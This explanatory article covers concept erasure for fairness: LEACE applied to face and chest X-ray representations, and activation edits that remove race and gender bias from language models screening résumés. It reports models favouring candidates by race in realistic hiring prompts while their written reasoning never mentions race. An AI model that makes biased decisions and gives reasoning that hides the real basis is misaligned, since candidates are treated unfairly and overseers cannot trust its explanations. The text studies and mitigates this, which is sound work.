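Real representations behave much like the example. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to four image models' representations of faces, using 85 pairs of attributes such as smiling and high cheekbones. After the edit, a linear predictor of the erased attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the edit, as the theorem requires, and 0.54 to 0.55 on new faces. A small neural network scored 0.86 to 0.90. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can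 stop every nonlinear predictor without damaging the representation, unless someone knows in detail how the data arose.

### When the attribute overlaps with the task

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on a classifier that predicted people's professions from short biographies. They erased gender from the representations and measured the difference in how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession.

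| | Accuracy | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 19.8 points |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 8.4 points |
| After erasure, with the classifier refitted | 78.1% | 15.8 points |

The classifier in the second row was apparently fitted before the edit and then kept fixed. Refitting it after the edit undid about two-thirds of the improvement, even though the new classifier was also linear. The guarantee still held, because it ensures only that women and men get the same average score for "nurse", not that female and male *nurses* do.

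He and colleagues proved that these two kinds of equality conflict whenever the attribute is associated with the task. They used chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one.

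A perfect score would be 1 for images with a collapsed lung and 0 for all others. It would average 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. One way to make the averages equal is to subtract 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. A collapsed lung with a tube then scores 0.23, close to the 0 for a healthy lung without one. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can also tell from the score whether there is a tube, because collapsed lungs without a tube still score 1.

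Much the same happened with LEACE. A linear model's AUC for distinguishing images showing a collapsed lung and a tube from images showing neither fell from 0.95 to 0.61. For collapsed lungs without a tube, it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. He and colleagues therefore tried equalising the averages separately among patients with a collapsed lung and patients without one. The table compares the AUCs.

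| | No erasure | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model detecting a collapsed lung | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Neural network detecting a collapsed lung | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Their version recovers most of the lost accuracy for linear models and hides the tube about as well as the other method, though neither hides it well. The usual audits would have missed this failure. A linear test on the fitting data gave exactly 0.5, and an attacker who saw only the edited representations scored 0.80, less than the 0.89 achievable from the diagnosis alone. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so an auditor also has to test within each diagnosis.

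### Editing a language model that reads résumés

Erasure can also affect decisions directly if engineers edit a model's representations while it is running. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) describes doing this with language models that chose whom to interview. The study used about 110 real résumés from information technology and changed only the candidate's name and pronouns. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias.

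The instructions seemed to work in a simple prompt. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of Meta's culture from its careers page. Three leading commercial models of the time then favoured Black candidates by about 6 to 9 percentage points on average. Asking the models for brief reasoning removed most of that gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning they checked, even for 63 résumés where changing the name or pronouns had reversed the decision.

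The edit needs access to a model's internal numbers, so they tested it only on open-weight models. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on made-up cases that mention people of different races, and average its internal numbers for each group.
2. Take the difference between the two averages, with some rescaling, as the direction that represents race.
3. Find the midpoint between the groups along that direction.
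4. While the model reads a résumé, move its internal numbers to that midpoint, at every layer and every word.

They did the same for gender. For example, if one group averaged 3 along the direction and the other averaged 1, everyone's value would be set to 2. Setting the value to zero instead, as some earlier methods did, badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

The table shows the average racial gap in interview rates across the four instructions, calculated from the published rates. The gap is positive when Black candidates had the higher rate and negative when White candidates did.

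| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's description | With Meta's description, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 |

The averages look slightly better than the individual results because small gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After the edit, Mistral's gap ranged from 3.2 points in favour of White candidates to 1.8 points in favour of Black candidates, depending on the instruction. With so few résumés, chance could explain differences of that size. Mistral's gap in favour of women also shrank, from 6.8 points to 2.4.

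Karvonen and Marks also removed the names and added a line about the alumni network of either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. Gemma 3 12B favoured candidates from the Black colleges by 7.6 points before the edit to the model, and candidates from the White colleges by 2.1 points after it. They had found the direction for race without using any college names, so the change suggests that the model had inferred race from the college and used it, although a college also signals prestige and region.

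General ability fell only slightly for most models. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, dropped by 0.1 points for Mistral, 0.5 for Gemma 2, 1.1 for the larger Gemma 3 and 3.7 for the smaller one.

The edit closed the gap but also raised the acceptance rate for both groups. With Meta's description in the prompt, Gemma 3 12B accepted 48% of White candidates and 59% of Black candidates before the edit, and 67% of both afterwards. If the edit had only stopped the model from using race, one would expect a rate between 48% and 59%. Christian and Mazor's instructions had a similar side effect. An employer who edits a model should therefore also compare its decisions with a blinded baseline.

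An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) was less successful. According to Karvonen and Marks, it erased race from two smaller language models and reduced bias by about half, but worked poorly when the prompt format changed. Karvonen and Marks's own edit carried over from made-up cases to real résumés and to a second company's description, though they tested only Black and White candidates, and only men and women.

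### What erasure requires

An engineer can't find the direction for an attribute without examples labelled with it, so a hospital that has never recorded race can't erase race from its X-ray model. For language models, researchers can get around this by writing examples about invented people, as in Karvonen and Marks's method, but X-rays are harder to invent.

The erasure within each diagnosis was also less reliable for patients with a tube but no collapsed lung, because this group was small. The New Zealand data contained only about 170 images of such patients, and only about 100 of those were available for fitting each edit.

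Erasure can also test whether a model uses an attribute that has no input field to change, which redaction can't do. If erasing race from a model changes its decisions, the model may have been using race, or the edit may have damaged something else. Belrose and colleagues addressed this by comparing the effects of erasing a concept and erasing random directions. When they erased information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from every layer of a language model with 7 billion parameters, its prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left the error at 0.69, so the model did rely on parts of speech. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated that reliance.
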